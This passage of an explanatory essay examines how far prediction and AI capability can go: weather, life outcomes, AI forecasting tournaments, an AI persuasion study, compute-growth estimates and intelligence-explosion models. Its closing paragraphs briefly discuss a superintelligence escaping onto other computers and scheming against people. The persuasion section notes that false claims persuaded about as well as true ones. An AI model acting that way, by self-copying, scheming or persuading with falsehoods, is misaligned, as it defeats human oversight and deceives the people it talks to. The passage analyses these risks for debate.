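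Vonich and Hakim reply that their forecasts matched the real atmosphere, not just another run of the model. They think large-scale weather may depend only weakly on small-scale errors. They could be right, but showing this would require forecasts made without knowledge of later weather, and they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to find such starting conditions in real time.

The two-week limit on forecasting applies to the weather on a particular day, but averages over longer periods can follow slow changes such as ocean warming. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) trained a model to predict only the slowly changing parts of the weather. Its forecasts were about as good as those of the leading physics-based system, and better on several measures five to six weeks ahead.

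AI models have learned to forecast the weather from about 40 years of data, which disproves one supposed limit. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an old estimate that learning to forecast from records alone would take 10^30 years of data. That estimate assumed that a forecaster would search for a past day that closely matched today, but AI models learn general patterns instead.

### Predicting how a child's life will go

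Researchers who try to predict people's lives have no equations like those that weather forecasters use. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik et al., 2020) tested how well anyone could predict life outcomes, using a study that had followed about 4,200 American families since the birth of a child around 2000. The researchers had nearly 13,000 pieces of information about each family, collected between the child's birth and age nine.

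They invited other researchers to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, whether the family had been evicted or was struggling to afford basic needs, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training. Each team saw the outcomes for half the families and could use any method to predict the rest. In all, 160 teams submitted predictions. Salganik and colleagues scored them with

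R² = 1 − (squared errors of the predictions) / (squared errors from always guessing the average).

A perfect prediction has an R² of 1, and guessing the average has an R² of 0. The best scores were only about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means the typical error is just 11 per cent smaller than from guessing the average, and an R² of 0.05 means it is less than 3 per cent smaller. The best entries were only slightly better than a simple formula that used three facts about the mother and an earlier measurement related to the outcome.

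Even so, low scores don't show that these outcomes are mostly chance. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, which suggests that their methods found much the same patterns and missed the same events. But about 2,100 families is a small sample for learning how 13,000 facts interact, so the teams may have been limited by too little data rather than by how predictable the outcomes are. The survey also left out things that could have mattered, such as a helpful neighbour or a parent's new illness. And because the competition took place in 2017, it doesn't show what today's AI could do with the same data or with much more.

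### The irreducible-error argument

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that chess is a misleading guide to most useful work. People fall far short of the best possible chess because they can't calculate enough. In many other tasks, Narayanan and Kapoor expect a lot of error that no amount of skill could remove, and they think people are already close to that limit. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting political events such as elections. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

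The argument is easiest to see in the *Brier score*, the usual measure of forecasting accuracy. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a true probability p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

A forecaster's average squared error comes partly from chance in the event itself, which no skill can remove, and partly from the gap between the forecast and the true probability. For an event with a 70 per cent chance, a perfect forecaster averages 0.21 and someone who says 80 per cent averages 0.22. A better forecaster can therefore improve by at most 0.01 on someone whose probabilities are always off by ten percentage points.

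However, p depends on what the forecaster can find out. A candidate who seems to have a 70 per cent chance of winning based on public polls might seem to have a 95 per cent chance to someone who has read every local newspaper. The irreducible part would then fall from 0.21 to about 0.05. Faster reading and better data can therefore reduce error that seemed irreducible.

In Asia Times, the economist Noah Smith extends the idea to everyday judgement. He suggests that AI may eventually far surpass the mathematician Terence Tao at mathematics but never be much better than a thoughtful person at choosing a place for lunch. Nobody has measured how good a lunch recommendation could be.

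### AI forecasters in 2026

Political forecasting is a good test of Narayanan and Kapoor's claim because AI has only just caught up with the best people. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported average Brier scores (lower is better) of 0.081 for *superforecasters*, people with unusually accurate track records, and 0.101 for the best AI model. In February 2026 Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting tournaments, reported that people were still ahead and projected that AI might pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027.

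By July, AI had probably matched skilled human forecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's own questions, according to the institute. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) explains that the difference between them was too small to tell from chance. On 5 September, an AI won Metaculus's seasonal cup for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). Among hundreds of entrants, other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth.

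These reports give the finishing order but not the winner's margin, and one tournament win is weak evidence of greater skill. In the earlier example, it would take about 340 separate questions to clearly distinguish the perfect forecaster's 0.01 advantage from luck. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose writer works with an AI forecasting company, compares recent tournaments to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head tests.

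Some AI forecasters have also made money on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. A developer at Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, according to Hindustan Times. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that another founder claimed to be beating the stock market by 25 per cent. These are the most successful cases, and we don't know how many similar attempts lost money.

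A profit that large doesn't require a large advantage in accuracy. If an AI won 55 per cent of its bets at even odds and staked a tenth of its money each time, its money would typically grow by about 0.5 per cent per bet. At that rate, $35 would become $1.94 million after about 2,200 bets, or seven months at ten bets a day.

So far, this evidence fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, since AI has matched the best people without clearly surpassing them. But AI would pass through the human level even if the limit on the task were much higher, as it did in chess. The critique *AI is not normal technology* describes the predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be, which is premature for forecasting. The trend over the next few years would be stronger evidence, because AI scores should level off just above those of superforecasters if the limit is near.

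*Tetlock Among the Machines* gives a reason to expect more progress from AI forecasters, which still can't read some web pages, are sometimes overconfident and miss connections that people would make. They also do research that people rarely have time for. For example, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another.

People may still be better than AI at predicting what would happen if somebody made a particular choice. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on such questions in a test about a year earlier, and that experts thought it was still behind the best superforecasters. These questions matter most to people making decisions, but they are harder to score because only one of the choices is ever made.

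Ordinary people are far from the limit at forecasting. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters predicted them 60 days ahead. Whether human performance is near the limit therefore depends on which people we consider.

### Persuasion by text

AI's lead in persuasion is larger. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues paid participants to rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with a person or an AI trying to persuade them. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how much more agreement rose after these chats than after a chat about an unrelated topic.

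| Persuader | Average change in agreement |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen people | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics and spent hours preparing, and they could win up to £1,000. For the coached round, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI still led by 4.1 points, a margin nearly as large as the coached debaters' lead over the randomly chosen people.

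Speed explains most of this lead. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to about a debater's length and speed, it was almost exactly as persuasive as the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

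People may therefore be close to the limit of what someone can achieve with a few short messages, but far from the limit of what a conversation can achieve. The slowed-down AI's results don't prove that people are close to the limit with short messages, because another model, or one trained to write short messages, might do better.

A separate experiment tested whether the AI could get people to donate some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7. This is evidence against the idea that experts are near the limit of persuasion in general. But the stakes were small, and giving a few pence to charity is hardly acting against one's own interests, so the experiment doesn't test Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower prediction.

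Most of the effect on opinions also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, leaving a gap of 1.5 points. No effect on donations was detectable after four and a half months. Lasting persuasion may have a much lower limit than persuasion in the moment, because people hear other arguments and forget old ones. The participants were also paid to read the messages, unlike most people outside a study.

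### Where the room for improvement is

The table compares the best people and machines with the task limit.

| Task | Best people | Best machines | Task limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | Tinsley: about seven losses in 45 years | Never lose | A draw, proved in 2007 |
| Two-player limit poker | Narrowly lost to a flawed program in 2008 | Lose at most about 0.001 big blinds per hand | No loss on average |
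| Chess endings with up to seven pieces | Grandmasters miss some wins | Perfect, using tables | Known exactly |
| Whole game of chess | Elo 2,882 | About 3,600, on a different scale | Probably a draw |
| Go | Ke Jie lost with a two-stone head start | Far ahead of people, but with exploitable weaknesses | Unknown |
| Daily weather | A day or two without computers | About 9 to 10 days | About two weeks, disputed |
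| Life outcomes at age 15 | Not tested | R² of about 0.05 to 0.2 | Unknown |
| Political and other world events | Superforecasters | About equal to superforecasters | Unknown |
| Changing opinions by text | 9.7 points | About 13 points | Unknown |

People tend to perform furthest below the best possible level when the necessary information is available but using it takes more calculation, memory or speed than they have. Chess and Go are examples, as is a text conversation in which a persuader has to find and type dozens of facts. Games also let a machine practise millions of times and find out at once whether it won. There is little room for improvement where skilled people already make almost no mistakes that affect the result, as in Tinsley's checkers play, or where the outcome depends on events nobody can observe in time.

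A low human score doesn't by itself show whether a task has room for improvement. Smith suggests that some events that look random may follow patterns too complicated for a person to grasp or explain, as the rules of language seem to be. One test is to give a learning system more computation or more data and see whether its score rises. In the life-outcomes competition, complicated methods barely beat a formula with four inputs, so more computation alone would probably not have helped much. Whether more data would help is unknown, because nobody has repeated the competition with a million families.

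## How much room is left above today's AI, and what would it buy?

Computers passed people at chess and Go partly by using more and more computation, so it matters how much more they could get. A useful starting point is Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits* (2025). Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls the note rough and says it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions.

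Forethought estimates how much effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, could still grow. It finds room for about 12 orders of magnitude from software, 6 from chips and 5 from energy on Earth, for a total of 23. If AI could use all the Sun's light, energy would add 14 instead of 5, for a total of 32. These figures ignore regulation and other human obstacles.

### Twelve orders of magnitude from software

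The software estimate starts with the computation a person's brain does by age 30. If the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second, the middle of Carlsmith's range, the total over those 30 years (about 10^9 seconds) is about 10^24 FLOP.

Forethought compared the human figure with the projected training compute of GPT-6, which did not exist in March 2025. It assumed that training compute would grow as much from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it had from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which gave 10^29 FLOP, or 100,000 times the human figure. If a FLOP is as useful in the model as in a brain, software has at least five orders of magnitude left to gain.

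Both inputs are uncertain. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra but has not published its training compute. Carlsmith's range extends a hundredfold above and below the brain figure, so this uncertainty alone would put the gap anywhere from three to seven orders of magnitude. Oddly, the method also gives a larger estimate of the room for improvement when a developer uses more computation to reach the same ability.

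People are not the best possible learners either, so Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden added another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025). The table shows the factors they multiplied.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Much more data for a network as large as the brain | 10 to 100,000 times |
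| More time spent on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the differences that make some people more able | 3 to 10 times |
| A better basic learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Direct communication between copies instead of language | 3 to 10 times |

The low figures multiply to about 7,000, or roughly four orders of magnitude, and the high ones to about 10^14. Davidson and Houlden cut the top of the range to ten orders of magnitude because some of the factors may overlap. Adding five orders for the gap between GPT-6 and a person gives a range of 9 to 15 orders, with a midpoint of 12.

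The first factor is the largest and one of the least certain. In 2022 a DeepMind team found that language models use computation best when trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. A brain has about 10^14 synapses but gets only about 10^9 data points in 30 years, assuming one per second. If brains followed the same rule, a smaller network trained on more data could match a brain with 10,000 to 100,000 times less computation.

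But the DeepMind team's formula also implies that this smaller network would need only about 250 million parameters and eight billion tokens. That is about the scale of the smaller versions of GPT-2, a 2019 model that was far below human ability. So either brains don't follow the formula, or a second of human experience teaches far more than one token does.

In a LessWrong discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, one of its authors said that the estimates of these gains came from asking various people to guess. He called these estimates "especially speculative" and agreed that the true uncertainty was much wider than in the model.

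### Six from chips

Forethought assumed that chips in early 2025 could do about 10^13 FLOPs per joule. At the Landauer limit, a joule can erase about 3 × 10^20 bits. An operation on eight-bit numbers takes in two numbers and returns one, so it loses about eight bits. Forethought rounded this up to ten to allow for intermediate steps. The limit is then 3 × 10^19 FLOPs per joule, about three million times the assumed figure for early 2025.

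Physics determines the heat from erasing a bit, but the chip's design determines how many bits each operation erases. *The next AI winter will be due to energy costs*, a LessWrong post, assumes about a million erasures per FLOP, though for a games console, which uses more precise arithmetic. With that figure, the limit would be only about 30 times better than Forethought's starting point.

Ten erasures per operation already assumes some reversible computing, since a conventional eight-bit multiplier has about 10,000 transistors by Cannell's estimate. If each transistor erased one bit per multiplication, and reliably erasing each bit took one electronvolt, chips could improve by a factor of only about 60.

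That is within a factor of four of an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Epoch thinks current chip technology could become about 200 times more efficient, and Forethought uses this estimate for the first two of its six orders of magnitude. The other four would require a different kind of computer. Fully reversible computers could go further.

### Five from energy on Earth, or fourteen from the Sun

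Forethought estimates that AI used between 0.1 and 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity in early 2025. It supposes that this share could grow a hundredfold, and that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy captures today. Together, these increases would multiply the energy available to AI by 300,000, a little over five orders of magnitude.

Five orders of magnitude more power would give AI roughly 5 × 10^14 watts. Solar panels that turn 20 per cent of sunlight into electricity would have to cover about a tenth of the Earth's land to supply that much. This is physically possible, but people might not allow it.

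Capturing sunlight in space adds nine more orders of magnitude, since the Sun gives off about two billion times as much light as reaches the Earth. Even then, AI would use less than 1 per cent of the Sun's output, so the physical limit is higher than Forethought's figure.

The chip and energy terms depend on each other. Chips close to the Landauer limit run slowly, so doing the same work in the same time takes many more of them, and Forethought's estimate doesn't include the materials needed to make them.

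| Source of improvement | Orders of magnitude | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the efficiency of human learning | 5 | Guesses about GPT-6 and the brain |
| Surpassing human learning | 7 (range 4 to 10) | Guesses by people consulted |
| Better chips of the current kind | 2 | Engineering forecast |
| New kinds of chip, up to the Landauer limit | 4 | Physics, plus a judgement about erasures per FLOP |
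| More energy on Earth | 5 | Physics, plus a judgement about AI's share |
| Energy from the rest of the Sun's light | 9 | Physics |

Physics therefore supports much of the hardware estimate but none of the software estimate, because no known law gives the minimum computation needed to train a system of a given ability. Forethought's figures also vary. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), published the same month, puts the software figure at 13 orders of magnitude instead of 12.

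### How long would the software gains take?

Genewein and colleagues cite measurements of how quickly algorithms improve. The computation needed to match the best image-recognition program of 2012 has fallen about threefold a year, and language models have improved at a similar or higher rate. A more recent estimate based on many tests is about sixfold a year. Improving algorithms by 12 orders of magnitude would take about 25 years at a steady threefold a year, or about 15 years at sixfold.

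There is good reason to doubt that the rate will stay steady, because research tends to get harder as a field matures. For example, keeping up the historical growth in the number of transistors on a chip now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

Some of the past gains may also have depended on bigger computers, because each increase in hardware let researchers look for easy improvements that worked only at the new scale. OpenAI partly removed this effect by tracking how much computation a fixed level of skill required. It found that efficiency doubled every 16 months, compared with every nine months in Epoch's estimate. At OpenAI's rate, a gain of 12 orders of magnitude would take 53 years.

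No one has observed an improvement close to that size. Davidson and Houlden mention a 100-fold gain over three years in training a model as good as GPT-2, and they know of no measured gain much larger.

Progress could also speed up if AI took over AI research, because every improvement in software would then provide more or better researchers. Davidson and Houlden describe this with a number r, the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort so far doubles. In their model, each doubling takes

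2^(p(1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before. The number p, about 0.3, is small because extra researchers working side by side get in each other's way and have to share the same computers. If r is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last. With the median estimate of 1.2, each takes 3 per cent less time. At the ends of their range, each takes 37 per cent longer (r = 0.4) or 14 per cent less time (r = 3.6).

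Davidson and Houlden also assume that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings, or two of the 12 orders of magnitude, and progress slows from then on. Even so, they estimate about a 60 per cent chance that AI would produce more than three years of progress, at the recent pace, in one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would produce more than ten.

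The main objection is that AI research requires both ideas and computation for experiments, and the model holds the supply of computation fixed. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* answers that better algorithms also reduce the computation needed for each experiment and training run, so the same computers can run more of them. This helps only if small experiments reliably predict what works in large models.

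### What does more effective compute buy?

*Scaling laws* are formulas that predict how a model's error falls as it gets larger and trains on more data. The formula that the DeepMind team fitted in 2022 is

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

where L is the average error in predicting the next token, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A and B are constants. The error L is in bits, and a model that always predicted the next token with certainty would score zero. More parameters shrink the second term and more data shrink the third, but neither affects E, which is about 2.4 bits.

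If a developer splits computation optimally between model size and training data, ten times as much computation cuts the removable part of the error by about 30 per cent. For Chinchilla, the model the team built to test the formula, the removable part was about 0.36 bits. A thousand times more computation would reduce it to 0.12 bits, and a trillion times more to 0.005. Most of the possible improvement therefore comes from the first few orders of magnitude.

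Using twelve orders of magnitude more physical compute would also require about four million times as much text, which doesn't exist. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. Models can generate more data by practising in simulations, or by spending longer on a problem and then learning from their best answers, but nobody knows how far this can go.

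Part of E is irreducible error, since no reader could be sure which name a novelist will choose for a character. But E is only the constant that best fits a set of experiments, and part of it may come from the type of model used.

Small changes in average error can still make a large difference to what a model can do. A model that gets each step of a 20-step proof right 90 per cent of the time completes 12 per cent of such proofs. At 99 per cent per step, it completes 82 per cent. The decisive steps may be such a small part of all text that this improvement barely changes the average error.

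Davidson and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the remaining room in jumps between past models. They treat a thousandfold increase in effective compute as one "GPT-sized" jump, like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 or from GPT-3 to GPT-4. They estimate that there is room for about four more such jumps from better software, two from better chips, and another two to five from more chips and energy. This is easier to picture than 32 orders of magnitude, but it assumes that the next thousandfold increase will improve AI as much as the last one did.

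A developer can also split effective compute between running more copies of an AI, running them faster and making them more capable. Davidson and Houlden report an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that a millionfold increase might provide 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and noticeably more capable. By this estimate, a company could go from 30,000 AI researchers thinking at 30 times human speed to 30 million thinking at 120 times human speed.

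### A collective of ordinary learners

Genewein and colleagues list the advantages that digital systems gain from more computation. These systems can read several books in seconds, think faster, hold more in working memory, move to a better computer and copy themselves exactly. They can also pause for any length of time and restart from a backup.

Copies of a neural network working as a group may benefit most from sharing experience. After a day's work, each copy can calculate how its connection strengths should change. A computer can then average those changes and apply the result to every copy.

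Suppose each copy of an AI learned no more from an experience than a person would, so that a year in a job taught it what a year would teach an employee. If 10,000 copies each spent a year in a different job and then combined what they had learned, every copy would have 10,000 years of experience, or about 250 working lives, which is more than any person could acquire.

In practice, combining what different copies have learned would lose some of it. Training a network on one job can make it worse at others. A copy that learns from a recording of another copy's decisions can also draw the wrong lesson, for instance if the recording leaves out what the other copy knew at the time.

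The amount of thinking would be enormous in any case. In Greenblatt's example, the first group would do 900,000 researcher-years of thinking per year and the second 3.6 billion. For comparison, the world has about nine million researchers. Genewein and colleagues informally define a superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of experts working together for ten years, while taking at most a tenth of the time. Thirty thousand experts would do 300,000 years of work in ten years, which the first group would match in four months.

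Falling costs would make large groups affordable. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the cost of running a fixed AI task keeps falling fourfold a year, a task that costs $1 billion to run today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

But these totals don't measure the quality of the work. Identical copies share the same blind spots, so 10,000 copies of KataGo would all have lost to the trick that beat one of them. Human organisations benefit from people who know different things and disagree. Genewein and colleagues note that today's groups of AI agents mostly gain by working in parallel, with little real specialisation, and they treat the benefit of combining near-identical systems as an open question.

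Copies might still organise themselves better than people do. A company needs layers of managers because one person can talk to only a few others at a time. An AI chief executive could hold a separate conversation with every employee at once, which would remove many of those layers.

### Experiments, construction and missing knowledge

Faster thinking helps less when the work includes waiting. A research project with ten rounds, each consisting of one month of thinking and a six-month experiment on living animals, would take 70 months. If thinking became 1,000 times faster, the project would still take about 60 months. If better thinking also halved the number of rounds, it would take about 30. In projects like this, choosing the right experiments matters much more than thinking quickly.

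Simulations can replace experiments only where they are accurate enough. Genewein and colleagues list living organisms, economies and the weather among the systems that are hard to simulate with enough precision. Software research has an advantage because its experiments already run on computers.

Construction causes further delays. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training a new leading AI model takes about three months, getting a new chip technology into production takes many months, and building new chip factories takes years. Nvidia's sales, which they use as a rough guide to growth in the stock of AI chips, had been doubling about once a year. At that pace, five orders of magnitude would take 17 years and fourteen would take 47. Robots that built more robots and factories might shorten this considerably.

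AI could speed up physical work before such robots exist. *The industrial explosion* describes a stage in which AI directs human workers and makes them about as productive as today's best workers, or more so. This takes no new machinery, but the gain is limited by how efficiently people can work.

A superintelligence would also start with incomplete knowledge, as weather forecasters do. Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, suggests a deeper problem, the *abstraction barrier*. Today's models learn mainly from concepts that people have already put into words, so they may be unable to form fundamentally new ones from raw observations.

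Genewein and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton in that text. They think it very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity. The barrier is only a hypothesis, and people at that time couldn't have reached the theory by reasoning alone either. AI systems have produced new mathematics in 2026, but mathematicians had already defined the concepts and could check the results without an experiment. A discovery in physics that required a new concept would be a better test of the hypothesis.

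### Could a superintelligence be weak in practice?

In 2026 these limits became the subject of a dispute about AI risk. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who had worked in the Trump administration, accused many people in AI safety of being vague about what a superintelligence could do. In his view, they too often assume that it could do anything simply because it is superintelligent. He accepts that AI poses catastrophic risks but thinks it is highly unlikely to cause human extinction.

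His critics replied that an AI would not have to be all-powerful to be extremely dangerous. Species have often driven others extinct without being vastly more intelligent than them. People might also give AI control of weapons or direct access to biological laboratories, and then even a system well short of superintelligence could do enormous harm.

Ball is right that a claim about what a superintelligence could do should explain how it would do it. But the critics also have a strong point about access, because control of weapons or laboratories would remove some of the delays and obstacles that make intelligence weak on its own. How much a superintelligence could do also depends on the task. One participant in the dispute thought that causing extinction with a biological weapon might be too difficult even for a superintelligence, but that escaping onto other computers, persuading people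 and scheming against them clearly would not be. That distinction fits the physical delays, since software can copy itself in minutes but a new pathogen has to be made and tested in living cells.
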